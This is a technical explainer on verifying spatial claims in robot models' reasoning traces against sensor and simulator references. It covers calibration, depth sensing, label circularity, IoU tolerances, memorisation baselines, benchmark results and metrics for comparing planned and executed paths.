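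A camera calibration error can affect one spatial relation and not another. If the camera measures both the cup and the plate, a sideways error moves both positions equally, so their left-to-right order stays correct. If the camera measures the cup but the gripper's position comes from joint readings, the full error shifts the measured distance between them. With a "left of" threshold of 5 cm and an uncertainty of 1 cm, a checker should not score claims when the measured distance is between 4 and 6 cm.

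### What cameras, markers and reconstructions can settle

Joint sensors cannot locate the cup. A depth camera can, because it measures a distance *Z* for each pixel, and the projection formula then works in reverse:

$$X = \frac{(u - c_x)\,Z}{f_x}, \qquad Y = \frac{(v - c_y)\,Z}{f_y}.$$

Applying this to every pixel in the cup's mask gives a set of points on the cup's surface. *RADAR* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses such measurements to score real robots without a human observer. Software builds a three-dimensional model of the workspace from the images of two fixed depth cameras in different positions. It then compares the box around the moved object with a target box by dividing the volume they share by the volume they cover together.

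Chen and colleagues argue that a detector working on flat images cannot do this job because it lacks the depth information needed to tell whether an object is hovering above its target. From directly overhead, a cup held just above a plate and a cup standing on it cover almost the same pixels. They also report that the average 3D overlap fell from 0.261 to 0.068 when they added sensor noise. That drop measures how poorly the tested robot models handled noisy input, so it can't be used to estimate the error in the reference.

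Depth cameras often give poor readings on glass and shiny metal, and they measure only the surface that faces them. On a round cup 8 cm wide, seen from the side, the visible points lie on average about 3 cm nearer to the camera than the cup's centre. Using their average as the cup's position would add a larger error than the 1 cm of miscalibration above. A second camera on the other side or a known model of the cup can correct this error.

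Markers avoid this problem for objects that can carry them. A marker is a printed pattern of known size that lets a camera system determine an object's position, orientation and identity. Markers don't work well on soft objects. They may also change the robot model's behavior if they appear in its camera images, but placing them where only a separate camera can see them prevents this.

Contact is harder to measure on a real robot than in a simulator. In *Test-Time Spatial Reasoning for Robot Manipulation Using Generative Real-to-Sim*, Kapelyukh, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a robot lower each object until a force sensor on the arm registered a large enough increase, which they took to mean that the object had reached its support. They did this because their position estimates might not be exact enough for stacking. The sensor can show that the held object has touched something but not what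 it touched, so a checker still needs a position estimate to score "The cup is on the plate."

A reconstruction combines many measurements into a model of the whole scene. Liu and colleagues scan a scene with a depth camera from several viewpoints and build one version for realistic images and another with explicit surfaces for detecting collisions. They align the model with the robot using iterative closest point (ICP), which repeatedly pairs nearby points and moves one set to fit the other. The aligned model has the same scale and coordinates as the real scene, so a checker could measure the gap between any two surfaces in it.

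However, their quality scores compare rendered images with photographs, which does not measure how many millimetres a surface is out of place. The robot trials give a rough indication of the simulation's accuracy. Before the system replanned failed attempts, a rigid cube task succeeded in 80% of trials both in simulation and in reality, while a soft toy task succeeded in 60% of trials in simulation and 40% in reality. With ten trials per task, the soft toy gap is only two trials and could be chance, but the paper also lists inaccurate contact and deformation among its limitations, along with hidden surfaces and scenes that change after the scan.

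The system of Kapelyukh and colleagues needs only one view. It separates the objects, uses an image model to paint in hidden parts, and uses another model to generate a complete three-dimensional shape for each object. ICP then sets the size of each shape by fitting it to the measured depth points. In their experiments, complete shapes led to better plans than partial ones. But the hidden parts are a model's guess, so if a reasoning trace disagrees with the generated shape about the far side of a cup, a checker can't tell from that which model is wrong.

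A poor reconstruction of the scene can be worse than none. In one *ESI-Bench* experiment, the language model Gemini 3.1 answered questions about the shape of the triangle formed by three objects. It was right 27.5% of the time from a single view, 9.9% with a scene description from a reconstruction model called VGGT, and 70.8% with a description from the simulator's exact geometry. *ESI-Bench* reports that the most common fault in the VGGT failures inspected across tasks was duplication, in which one partly hidden object became several. In a trace check, a duplicate bowl could make a clear reference to "the bowl" look ambiguous.

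| Source | Claims it can settle | Claims it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Joint sensors | Direction of movement, gripper position in space | Where the objects are |
| Joint sensors and a calibrated camera | Gripper pixel, path in the image after the movement | Where the objects are |
| Object detector | Presence of a visible object, its box, left and right in the image | Depth, contact |
| Depth camera | Position of visible surfaces, "in front of", "above" | Hidden parts, light contact, many glass objects |
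| Marker | Position, orientation and identity of a rigid object | Anything without a marker |
| Force sensor and finger width | Whether the gripper holds something or has touched something | Which object it is |
| Aligned reconstruction | Distances between scanned surfaces, probable contact | Changes since the scan, exact contact with soft objects |

No single source covers every claim type, so a real setup will usually combine several. For claims that these sources can't settle, some researchers use a vision-language model to check them against the images, but Chen and colleagues warn that these models can hallucinate too.

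### When labels and reference share a source

A detector is the cheapest reference for boxes on real images, but it may also have produced the labels that the model learned from. Zawalski and colleagues labelled more than 2.5 million robot steps automatically in seven days. Their pipeline handled the fields as follows:

- For OBJECTS, a vision-language model described the scene, and the detector Grounding DINO searched for the objects named in the description and the instruction. The pipeline kept a detection if its confidence was above 0.3 for the box and 0.2 for the match with the text.
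- For GRIPPER, two vision models, OWLv2 and SAM, located the gripper in the images. The software paired these pixels with positions from the robot's joints and fitted a projection for each recording, then used the projected points as labels.
- For MOVE, the software used proprioception.
- For PLAN and SUBTASK, the language model Gemini 1.0 wrote the text, partly from the list of movements.

If a model is trained on Grounding DINO's boxes and then scored by Grounding DINO, the score measures how well the model imitates the detector. Suppose the detector finds the screwdriver in 90 of 100 images and boxes a hammer instead in the other 10. A model that copies the detector exactly agrees with it in all 100 images. A model that always finds the screwdriver agrees in only 90, so the less accurate model scores higher.

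A checker can miss omissions just as easily. If a glass regularly falls below the detector's confidence cut-off, it is absent from the training labels, and the model may learn to leave it out. A checker that uses the same detector and cut-off would not detect the glass either, so it would report no error.

The gripper labels are less affected by random mistakes. The fitting method, RANSAC, repeatedly fits a projection to small random samples of points and keeps the one that most of the data support, so a few bad detections have little influence. But RANSAC can't correct a consistent bias. If OWLv2 and SAM always mark a point near the wrist, the fitted projection will too, and a checker that repeats the procedure won't detect the error. A separately calibrated camera would reveal it.

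Movement labels come from physical measurement, so a checker can reasonably use the same joint sensors to see which way the robot went. The main risk is that the labeling program and the checker make the same mistake in their conventions, such as swapping left and right. Gemini received only text, so a subtask label such as "The robot has grasped the carrot" is probably based on a "close gripper" phrase in the list of movements. A missed grasp could get the same label as a successful one.

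Using a different detector reduces the circularity but may not remove it, because detectors often learn from similar images and make similar mistakes. Hand-drawn boxes on a few hundred images give a more independent reference. Another option is to run the labelling detector on simulated images and score its boxes against the simulator. This measures the detector's error, which helps in judging how much of a robot model's error could have come from the detector.

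### What noisy labels did to robot performance

Label errors can also affect how well the robot works. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* assembled 978,743 labelled robot recordings, about 2,590 hours, from five public datasets. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained the same model with different reasoning fields and measured success on VLABench, a set of simulated tasks. Some versions trained only on VLABench recordings, which were labelled by replaying them in the simulator. Others trained first on automatically labelled recordings from Bridge, the collection of real recordings that Zawalski and colleagues had used.

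The researchers also tried reasoning dropout, which replaces the reasoning with an empty block in about half of the training examples while the model still learns the same actions. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with a model trained without reasoning.

| Reasoning field | VLABench only (19.0% without reasoning) | Bridge first (25.2% without reasoning) | Bridge first, with dropout (25.2% without reasoning) |
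|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper position | −0.7 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
| Object boxes | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| Movement phrase | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Future gripper path | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| All fields | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

Gripper positions and boxes did little harm when their labels came from the simulator. After training on Bridge, boxes alone lowered success from 25.2% to 19.1%, and dropout reversed most of the decline. The study attributes the decline to the detector, which can place quite different boxes on nearly identical frames, so the model learns inconsistent answers.

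This explanation fits the boxes better than the gripper positions. According to the study's appendix, gripper labels come from projection wherever calibrated cameras are available, because detecting the gripper directly is too unstable. Inaccurate calibration could have caused the loss instead. Bridge also differs from VLABench in its robot, cameras and use of real images, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of label quality. A cleaner test would be to train on the same recordings twice, once with accurate boxes and once with noisy ones.

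Adding more automatically labelled data did not help this type of model, even with dropout. Compared with no prior training, success on VLABench's familiar tasks was 1.0 point higher after training first on Bridge, and 3.6 points lower after training first on Bridge and three more datasets. The researchers attribute the decline to noise in the reasoning that comes before the action, though the added datasets also included other robots and scenes.

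To avoid bad labels, their labelling pipeline adds boxes only at selected frames or fixed intervals, omits them when detection is unreliable, and removes very small boxes and objects whose category keeps changing. A checker can use the same filters to clean its reference data, but the discarded frames are likely to be the difficult ones, where objects are small or partly hidden. Accuracy on the remaining frames may then overstate accuracy overall, which is another reason to report coverage.

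## Scoring bounding boxes, points and gripper positions

A claimed position almost never matches the reference position exactly, so a checker needs a measure of how far apart the two are and a rule for how far is too far. The right measure depends on the type of claim.

### Overlap, hits and distances

The usual measure for a box is IoU, computed here on areas in the image. Suppose the trace gives the cup's box as [60, 110, 92, 150] and the reference is [64, 110, 96, 150]. The boxes share 28 × 40 = 1,120 pixels and together cover 1,440, so the IoU is 0.78. Boxes that don't overlap score 0 whether they are one pixel apart or two hundred. Also reporting the distance between their centres distinguishes a near miss from a distant one, and Chen and colleagues do this in three dimensions for objects that a robot has moved.

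Some benchmarks compare the claimed box with the object's mask instead of a reference box. Scores from the two methods are not comparable. A correct box scores less than 1 against a mask, because the rectangle also covers pixels around the object. A round plate seen from above fills 79% of its bounding box, so a box that fits it exactly scores 0.79. A screwdriver lying diagonally might fill a quarter of its box, so an exact fit would score 0.25.

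The point in a claim such as "grasp the hammer at [120, 88]" is correct if it lies inside the hammer's mask, or inside the handle's mask if the handle is specified. This test gives no credit for near misses and is easy to pass on large objects. If a mask covers 30% of the image, a random point hits it 30% of the time.

For a gripper position, the natural measure is distance. In the cup trace, the model put the gripper at [148, 92], and the projected reference was [146, 96]. The model's image is squeezed, so a horizontal pixel there spans 2.5 camera pixels and a vertical one only 1.875. The checker should undo this before it computes a distance:

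$$d = \sqrt{(2 \times 2.5)^2 + (4 \times 1.875)^2} \approx 9 \text{ camera pixels}, \qquad 9 \times \frac{0.8 \text{ m}}{600} \approx 1.2 \text{ cm}.$$

The second step converts the pixel error to centimetres, using the gripper's distance from the camera and the focal length. At twice the distance, the same 9-pixel error would be 2.4 cm. Pixel error is enough to compare two models on the same images, but the error in centimetres is needed to judge whether it would spoil a grasp.

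| Claim | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Box around an object | IoU with the reference box | Small objects lose overlap quickly |
| Point on an object or part | Whether the pixel lies inside the mask | Large objects are easy to hit |
| Gripper position in the image | Distance in camera pixels or centimetres | No natural pass mark |
| Grasp pose in space | Distance in centimetres and angle in degrees | Requires a depth measurement |

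### When a trace lists several objects

An OBJECTS field may contain a dozen boxes, and the checker has to match each one to a reference object. It should match by name first, using a list of synonyms prepared beforehand so that "mug" can match a cup. It should use position only when several objects share a name.

Suppose two bowls are centred at horizontal pixel positions 100 and 140, and the trace gives two bowl boxes centred at 118 and 85. If the checker takes the boxes in order and matches each to the nearest free bowl, the first box gets the bowl at 100, 18 pixels away, and the second is left with the bowl at 140, 55 pixels away. The opposite pairing is clearly the better match, with errors of 22 and 15 pixels. A checker should therefore choose the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance or the largest total IoU. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems,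 finds this pairing quickly.

After matching, the errors fall into several kinds. The table in this example holds a cup, a plate, a screwdriver, a hammer and a bowl.

| Entry in the trace | What the reference shows | Verdict | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | The box fits the cup | Correct | 0.85 |
| plate | The plate is further to the left | Misplaced | 0.20 |
| screwdriver | The box surrounds the hammer | Wrong object | 0 |
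| sponge | The scene contains no sponge | Invented | 0 |
| (no entry) | The hammer and the bowl are visible | Two missed | none |

The average IoU of the four entries is 0.26. A model that drew a loose box around each of four real objects could get the same average without inventing an object or mistaking one for another, so the checker should count each kind of error separately. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) treats boxes on the wrong object as a separate class of error. Such a box may fit the wrong object perfectly, so tightening it would not correct the error.

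Models sometimes invent an object because the task requires it. *HEAL* (2025) gave language-model agents a list of the objects in a scene and tasks that mentioned others, such as a washing machine or a TV. Some models reasoned that the missing object must be there, then set goals for it. On real images, though, an object that seems invented may be one the reference detector missed, so a person should inspect a sample of these cases before reporting a rate.

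To count missed objects, the checker needs a rule for which objects the trace should list. GraspVLA generates a box only for its target, so omitting another object, such as the plate, is not an error. For a format that lists the whole scene, the checker can require every object that is mostly visible. *EPIC-Bench* (2026), a test of visual grounding for robots, has a strict version of this rule, under which the model must also return the right number of objects when a question concerns several.

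### A tolerance based on the reference error

Many benchmarks accept a box if its IoU is at least 0.5. Suppose an object has a true box of 40 × 40 pixels in the camera image, and the 1 cm calibration error from the earlier example shifts the reference by 7.5 pixels on both axes. A model that generates exactly the true box then scores

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{32.5^2}{2 \times 40^2 - 32.5^2} = \frac{1056}{2144} \approx 0.49.$$

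The claim is perfect and fails. For a box of width *w* and height *h*, with the reference shifted by *a* and *b* pixels, the general formula is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{r}{2 - r}, \qquad r = \Big(1 - \frac{a}{w}\Big)\Big(1 - \frac{b}{h}\Big).$$

The table applies it to square boxes with the same shift on both axes.

| Side of the true box | IoU of a perfect claim, 4-pixel shift | IoU of a perfect claim, 7.5-pixel shift |
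|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 40 pixels | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 80 pixels | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 160 pixels | 0.91 | 0.83 |

A fixed cut-off of 0.5 is thus too strict for small objects and can be too lenient for large ones. With a perfect reference, a 160-pixel box that is 29 pixels off on both axes still passes, although the error is almost 4 cm on each. *EPIC-Bench* uses a cut-off of 0.25, which suits small objects better but is even more lenient for large ones.

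A checker can derive the cut-off from its own reference error in three steps:

1. Take the differences between the reference and hand-marked positions, as in the calibration check, and find the error *e* that 95% of them stay below on each axis.
2. For each object, compute the IoU of a perfect box when the reference is off by *e* on both axes. This is the cut-off for that object.
3. Test the cut-off on deliberately wrong boxes, such as boxes around neighbouring objects. If these pass, leave the object unscored.

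With *e* = 6 pixels, the cut-off is 0.32 for a 20-pixel box, 0.57 for a 40-pixel box and 0.75 for an 80-pixel box. If the errors on the two axes are independent, a perfect claim passes at least 0.95² ≈ 90% of the time. That figure is an average over many sessions, and a perfect claim can fail in every frame of a session with an unlucky calibration.

This cut-off allows for error in the reference but not in the model's claim. A robot can often grasp an object despite a small error, and Chen and colleagues set their 3D threshold for each task based on how much spatial error it can tolerate. If a 9-pixel error is harmless, the checker can add 9 pixels to *e* and compute the cut-off for a shift of 15 pixels. For the 80-pixel box, the cut-off falls from 0.75 to 0.49, so the conventional 0.5 is about right, but only for that box size and task.

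For gripper distances, it is better to keep the two allowances apart. Suppose the reference is off by at most *e* and an error up to *t* is acceptable. A measured distance *d* then gives one of three results:

- If *d* ≤ *t* − *e*, the claim is acceptable.
- If *d* > *t* + *e*, the claim is wrong.
- Otherwise, the checker leaves the claim unscored.

With *t* = 3 cm and *e* = 1.2 cm, the checker accepts distances up to 1.8 cm and rejects those above 4.2 cm. The gripper claim in the cup trace passes because its distance is 1.2 cm. If *e* is larger than *t*, no measurement can confirm a claim until the reference improves. Similarly, the checker accepts a point if it is still inside the mask after the mask is shrunk by *e*, and rejects it if it is still outside after the mask is grown by *e*. When a pen is only a few pixels wide, shrinking its mask leaves almost no points to accept.

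Jitter is an error that can be measured without any reference. While a plate stands still in front of a fixed camera, its claimed box should stay still too, so any movement of the box comes from the model. Training labels from a detector can also jitter, and a model trained on them may reproduce this. A box that stays still can be wrong by the same amount in every frame, so measuring jitter gives only a lower limit on the error.

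### Scores per claim and per trace

Suppose a trace contains eight claims, and each is correct with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all eight are correct is

$$0.95^8 \approx 0.66.$$

A third of the traces therefore contain at least one error, although 95% of the claims are correct. With twenty claims per trace, only 36% of traces would be free of errors.

Errors in real traces are rarely independent. A model that misreads a dark image may misplace everything in it. With eight claims per trace and 95% of claims correct, the share of error-free traces could range from 60%, if no trace contains more than one error, to 95%, if all the errors fall in the same few traces. The per-claim score is the same in both cases, so a study should also measure and report the share of error-free traces.

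The per-trace score penalizes longer traces because they have more chances to fail. Also, an error in the box of a cup the robot is about to grasp matters far more than an error in the box of a towel at the edge of the table. Reporting results for the target object separately deals with both problems.

Repeated frames also make a result look more certain than it is. If the plate stays in the same place throughout a run, a hundred frames from that run are closer to one test of the plate's box than to a hundred, so margins of error should come from the variation between runs.

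### Baselines for a familiar table

High accuracy doesn't show that the model used the image. In many robot tests, the same objects are in nearly the same positions each time, so a model could learn the layout during training and repeat it. Suppose an object has an 80 × 80 pixel box, and the testers always place it within 1.5 cm (about 11 pixels at 0.8 m) of its usual spot on each axis. A program that always returns the same box at the usual spot never scores below 0.58, so it always passes a cut-off of 0.5.

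There is evidence that robot models learn positions in this way. In physical tests reported in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), when a target was moved to a place it had not occupied in training, the robot ignored it and reached for coordinates where distracting objects had stood during training. Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias (2026) warn in *Spa-Bench* that success on a fixed scene may come from memorised locations or movements. They trained robot models on some combinations of objects and spatial descriptions and tested them on others. Success fell from 67.5–73.3% on familiar combinations to 40.7–52.0% on new ones. On a matched set of the new scenes, the models succeeded in 81.7–89.2% of trials when the instruction named the object directly, so they could usually carry out the movement. Both studies measured actions, so they give a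 reason to suspect memorised positions in traces but don't show how common these are.

Two baselines can expose the problem. The first is a constant guess. For each object name, the checker scores the average box from the training data as if the model had generated it. For the gripper, it uses the average position at each time step, because robots often start from the same pose and make similar movements.

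The second is a shuffled comparison, in which the checker scores each trace against the reference state from another run of the same task with a different layout. Shuffling frames within a single run would leave most objects where they were, so the checker would count false matches as correct claims. If accuracy barely falls after shuffling, the claims describe the task's typical layout rather than the scene in front of the robot.

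The gain over a baseline can be expressed as

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{model accuracy} - \text{baseline accuracy}}{1 - \text{baseline accuracy}}.$$

A model with 92% accuracy has a skill of 0.47 if the constant guess reaches 85%, and of 0.91 if the constant guess reaches only 10%. If the constant guess reaches 100%, skill is undefined and the test can't measure perception, so the testers have to move the objects.

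Some models receive the robot's joint readings as input. With a fixed camera, they could learn to compute the gripper's pixel coordinates from those readings alone, so an accurate gripper position is weak evidence of how well they see.

### What benchmarks have measured

Recent benchmarks indicate how well general vision-language models locate things when asked directly. *BEAR* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 14 skills, with 4,469 questions drawn from photographs, videos and simulated scenes. GPT-5 scored highest overall. For comparison, five volunteers answered 40 questions per skill.

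| Task | GPT-5 | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Point to an object | 70.0% | 95.5% |
| Point to an object specified by its location | 63.7% | 92.0% |
| Point to part of an object | 54.9% | 93.5% |
| Box around an object (mean IoU) | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Box around an object specified by its location (mean IoU) | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Box around part of an object (mean IoU) | 0.35 | 0.82 |

You can't tell from a mean IoU of 0.41 how many boxes were usable, because a model that scores 0.82 on half the images and 0 on the rest has the same mean as one that always scores 0.41. Qwen2.5-VL-32B had mean IoUs of about 0.02 but pointed correctly in 27% to 43% of cases, so its very low IoUs could be due to a mismatch in coordinate format rather than poor vision. For example, the cup's box on a scale from 0 to 1,000 would be [234, 430, 359, 586], and a checker expecting pixels in a 256 × 256 image would score it as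 0.

Contact seems much harder for models to locate than objects. In *Action Without Interaction*, Harari, Sidorov and colleagues (2025) showed five models 99 short video clips in which a hand or object made or broke contact with something, and asked when and where this happened. They drew a 120 × 120 pixel box around the point a human annotator had marked and compared it with the model's box. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest mean IoU of the five models, 0.147, while two people who did the same task averaged 0.71.

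The score depends heavily on the measure. The boxes from Qwen2.5-VL contained the true contact point in all 99 clips, but their mean IoU was only 0.096. A large enough box will always contain the point. IoU depends on an arbitrary box size, because the true answer was a point and the researchers had to turn it into a box. They tried sizes from 20 to 200 pixels and reported the one that gave the models their best scores. At that size, the annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.57 IoU, which for two boxes corresponds to points about 18 pixels apart on each axis. With 40-pixel boxes, the same disagreement would give an IoU of about 0.18.

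The timing results show why a baseline must use the same tolerance as the model. Each clip had ten frames, and Gemini 3 Pro was within one frame of the right answer in 42.9% of cases. A random guess picks the exact frame 10% of the time, but lands within one frame about 28% of the time if the events are spread evenly. Harari and colleagues also included clips with no contact event. For these clips, four of the five models always named a frame and explained their choice. The fifth correctly reported no event in 18.2% of trials, compared with about 70% for people. The models did well at naming the objects, so a trace that correctly mentions a hand and a cup may still be wrong about whether they touch.

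More recent models are still inaccurate at locating the part of an object that matters for an action. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models in a set of tests called Embodied Agent Arena. In 70 cases, the model had to mark the region for an action, such as the handle to pull. Gemini 4 Argon had the best results, with a mean IoU of 0.356 for boxes and 0.441 for polygons, followed by Opus 5.5 with 0.311 and 0.397. These scores are not directly comparable with GPT-5's higher ones, because this benchmark compares rectangles with masks and tests functional regions. Nine of the ten models scored higher with polygons than with boxes, possibly because polygons can follow an irregular outline.

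The same models also gave a contact point for each case, and often the point was right and the box wrong, or the reverse. Over 350 predictions, Qwen-397B had a valid point but an unacceptable box 96 times, and got both right only 18 times. Gemini 4 Argon had an acceptable box but an invalid point 16 times. For one pair of scissors, its box had an IoU of 0.784, but its point missed the part to grasp. The same error occurred in four of five runs. A check that scores only the box would have passed a grasp in the wrong place. Some models chose the wrong object. In one scene, Opus 5.5 reached an IoU of 0.942, while three other models outlined different objects and scored 0.

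The average can also improve without any more boxes becoming usable. Huang and colleagues asked a smaller Qwen model to review nine of its own boxes, six of which extended beyond the image. The review brought all six inside the image and raised the mean IoU from 0.034 to 0.152, but no box reached the 0.5 needed to pass. A second kind of review, which used measuring tools, produced a slightly lower mean of 0.145, but one box passed. A study should therefore report both the average and the share of boxes that pass.

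### Accuracy inside robot traces

These benchmarks score answers to direct questions. A robot model's further training could improve its boxes, because it has seen similar tables and cameras many times, but it could also make them worse. Zawalski and colleagues report that their model and OpenVLA both lost the original model's ability to answer questions in conversation. A benchmark score for the original model may therefore be weak evidence about the robot model built from it.

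Few studies appear to have measured the accuracy of boxes or gripper positions in the traces robots produce while working. Zawalski and colleagues show example boxes and describe individual failures. They also note that one version of their model produced more faulty reasoning in a simulator than on real images of the same kind of robot, but they give no accuracy figure for either in the main text. *Fast ECoT* warns of inaccurate boxes, undetected objects and wrong labels. *DualVLA* (2025) scores written reasoning, but it has a prompted model rate it from 0 to 10 instead of computing box overlap.

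The closest result comes from *DexGraspVLA* (2025), which describes a system for grasping with a robot hand. A planner generates a box around the target, and a separate controller uses the box to carry out the grasp. The researchers tested the planner with 150 descriptions of objects in cluttered scenes, under different backgrounds and lighting, and judged 149 of the boxes correct. This is far better than the benchmark results above, but the test was easier. Each prompt described the object's appearance and location, and a box counted as correct if it tightly enclosed the object, which the paper does not define by an IoU value. The researchers also tested the planner separately, so the result doesn't show how accurate the boxes remain during a task, when the arm may block the view.

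*Point What You Mean* (2025) reports a similar figure for training labels. A model drew boxes on robot recordings, and a human annotator checked whether 50 of them marked the right target and covered enough of it. With a fixed overhead camera, 46 were correct (92%), though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 81% to 97%. Most of the errors involved heavy occlusion, unclear views of containers, or objects that looked nearly the same. These conditions also arise while a robot is working.

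*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* comes with public data, code and trained models, so the materials for a direct measurement already exist. Someone could run one of these models in a simulator with its reasoning switched on and save each trace with the simulator's state. Scoring the traces against those states, alongside the constant guess and the shuffled comparison, would supply the missing figure.

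## Comparing planned movements with what the robot does

A box around the cup is right or wrong as soon as the model generates it, but a planned path describes movement that hasn't happened yet. A checker therefore has to choose what to compare the path with, and that choice determines what the check measures.

| Question | Reference | When the answer is available |
|---|---|---|
| Could the robot make this movement? | Collision geometry and the arm's reach | Before the movement |
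| Did the robot make this movement? | The executed path, from the joint sensors | After the movement |
| Does this movement serve the task? | A demonstration or a test of the goal | Before the movement with a demonstration or a simulator, otherwise after it |

Reasoning-action consistency concerns whether a robot follows its plan, which is separate from whether it completes the task. A robot can follow its plan exactly and arrive at the wrong bowl, or abandon an impossible plan and still pick up the cup.

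### Whether the movement is possible

Liu and colleagues, whose system tries out movements in a virtual copy of the scene, accept a planned movement only if it passes every part of a test. In short form, for a movement with steps 1 to *T*, the test is

$$\text{accept} = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} R_t\Big) \cdot \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} C_t\Big) \cdot G.$$

*R<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if some combination of joint angles puts the gripper in the planned pose at step *t*. Finding such angles is called inverse kinematics. *C<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the robot and the rigid objects stay at least a set distance from the static scene, and *G* is 1 if the simulated final state meets the goal. Each term is otherwise 0, and the product is 0 if any term is 0.

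This works for deciding whether to run a plan, but a trace checker should report the factors separately, because *R* and *C* concern what is possible and *G* concerns the task. The checker also has to exempt intended contacts, because a cube resting on the table is at distance zero from it, and a strict reading of the clearance rule would reject any plan that starts with the cube there.

Paths in traces often have only a few waypoints, and the space between them needs checking too. Suppose two waypoints lie 25 cm apart on either side of a kettle 15 cm wide. Both are clear of the kettle, but the straight line between them goes through it. A checker can add a test point every centimetre or so, and should test the whole arm at each one, since the elbow can hit something the gripper misses. If the trace doesn't specify straight lines, a collision between waypoints shows only that the direct route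 is blocked.

A plan that succeeds in simulation can still fail on the robot. When a plan fails, Liu and colleagues' system can reset the scene, make a new plan and try it in simulation first. With this replanning, the soft toy and rigid cube tasks both succeeded in all ten simulated trials. On the robot, the soft toy task succeeded in eight of ten trials and the rigid cube task in nine of ten. The simulated contact forces can't exactly match the real ones, which matters most when a soft toy's arms and legs press against the edge of a basket. A checker can therefore trust a simulated collision with a kettle more than a simulated success in packing a toy.

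### Why a path in the image leaves depth open

MolmoAct and ThinkAct both plan the gripper's path as points in the image. Each point corresponds to a line of sight from the camera, and the gripper could be anywhere along it. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels looks straight down from 80 cm above the table, and a waypoint lies 60 pixels to the right of the image centre. If the gripper is at table height, it is 8 cm to the right of the camera's axis. If it is 20 cm above the table, it is 6 cm to the right. If an 18 cm tall kettle is at that spot, the higher movement clears it and the lower one hits it, though both appear at the same pixel.

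Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Spatial Trace with Reasoning in Vision-Language Models for Robotics*, avoid this by giving each waypoint a depth as well as a pixel position. They trained a model, RoboTracer, to generate such paths and built a benchmark of 100 photographs of cluttered scenes with measured geometry. A path passes if it starts on the right object, ends inside the right three-dimensional box and hits nothing on the way.

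| Model, given only the photograph | Endpoint correct in the image | All 3D conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21% | 6% |
| RoboTracer | 47% | 39% |

According to Zhou and colleagues, the general models often produced paths that floated above their target or ran into objects, because they judged depth poorly. RoboTracer's lead is unsurprising, since it had trained on this kind of task. The other two models got the image endpoints right far more often than the full paths, and this gap is more useful for a checker than RoboTracer's lead.

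Newer models still plan paths that look correct in the image but are wrong in three dimensions. Huang and colleagues tested models on 56 scenes from the same benchmark. OpenAI's Astra placed both ends of the path correctly in the image in 35 scenes, but 21 of those paths started or ended in the wrong place in three dimensions. Gemini 4 Argon placed both ends correctly in the image in 45 scenes, but 16 of those paths had the same error. A collision was the only fault in ten of Argon's paths and one of Astra's.

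When a trace contains only image points, filling in the missing depth from a depth map can make the checker report collisions that the plan does not imply. The map gives the distance to the first visible surface under each pixel, so a gripper that passes safely over a kettle would appear to touch it. A fairer test is to try a range of heights at each waypoint. If every height within the arm's reach leads to a collision, the path is impossible. If some sequence of heights avoids a collision, the test shows only that the path could be possible, and the checker should leave the claim unscored unless the trace gives depth elsewhere.

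### Measuring the distance between two paths

Once the robot has moved, the checker can project the gripper's measured positions into the image and compare them with the planned points. Two measures are common, in robotics as well as in automated driving. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between matching points, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last one:

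$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{p}_T - p_T \rVert,$$

where $\hat{p}_t$ is the planned point and $p_t$ is the reference point at the same moment.

Suppose a trace plans five points, and the robot's actual positions differ from them by 4, 6, 9, 15 and 26 camera pixels. The ADE is 60/5 = 12 pixels and the FDE is 26 pixels. For a gripper 0.8 m from a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, these come to

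$$12 \times \frac{0.8}{600} \approx 1.6 \text{ cm}, \qquad 26 \times \frac{0.8}{600} \approx 3.5 \text{ cm}.$$

The conversion covers only movement across the line of sight, so the true distances in space may be larger.

The five separate errors are worth keeping because different patterns of error can give the same ADE. Errors that grow from 4 to 26 pixels suggest that the robot gradually left the planned path. Five errors of 12 pixels would give the same ADE, but a constant offset suggests a calibration error or a different choice of point on the gripper. If the errors shrank from 26 to 4 pixels, the robot would have taken another route to nearly the same place, which may be good enough for picking up a cup.

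Both measures need a baseline, such as a path that stays at the gripper's starting position. The FDE of that path is the distance from the start to the robot's final position. An FDE of 26 pixels is therefore a good result if the robot ended 200 pixels from its start, but barely better than the baseline if it ended 30 pixels away.

Image points in a trace often have no times attached, so the checker must also decide which positions to match. Suppose the plan has points at 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 cm along a straight line, and the robot follows the line at half the expected speed. At the five times the checker samples, the robot has reached 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 cm. The ADE is 6 cm and the FDE is 10 cm, although the robot never left the planned line. Matching points by distance travelled removes this error, but the checker can then miss a robot that stops halfway. A checker should report errors in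 route and timing separately.

Some benchmarks use measures that don't need timestamps. The discrete Fréchet distance pairs the points of two paths in order, and can pair one point with several consecutive points on the other path. It is the largest distance between paired points, under the pairing that makes this distance smallest. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point on one path to the nearest point on the other. It ignores order, so a robot that follows the planned path backwards gets a perfect score.

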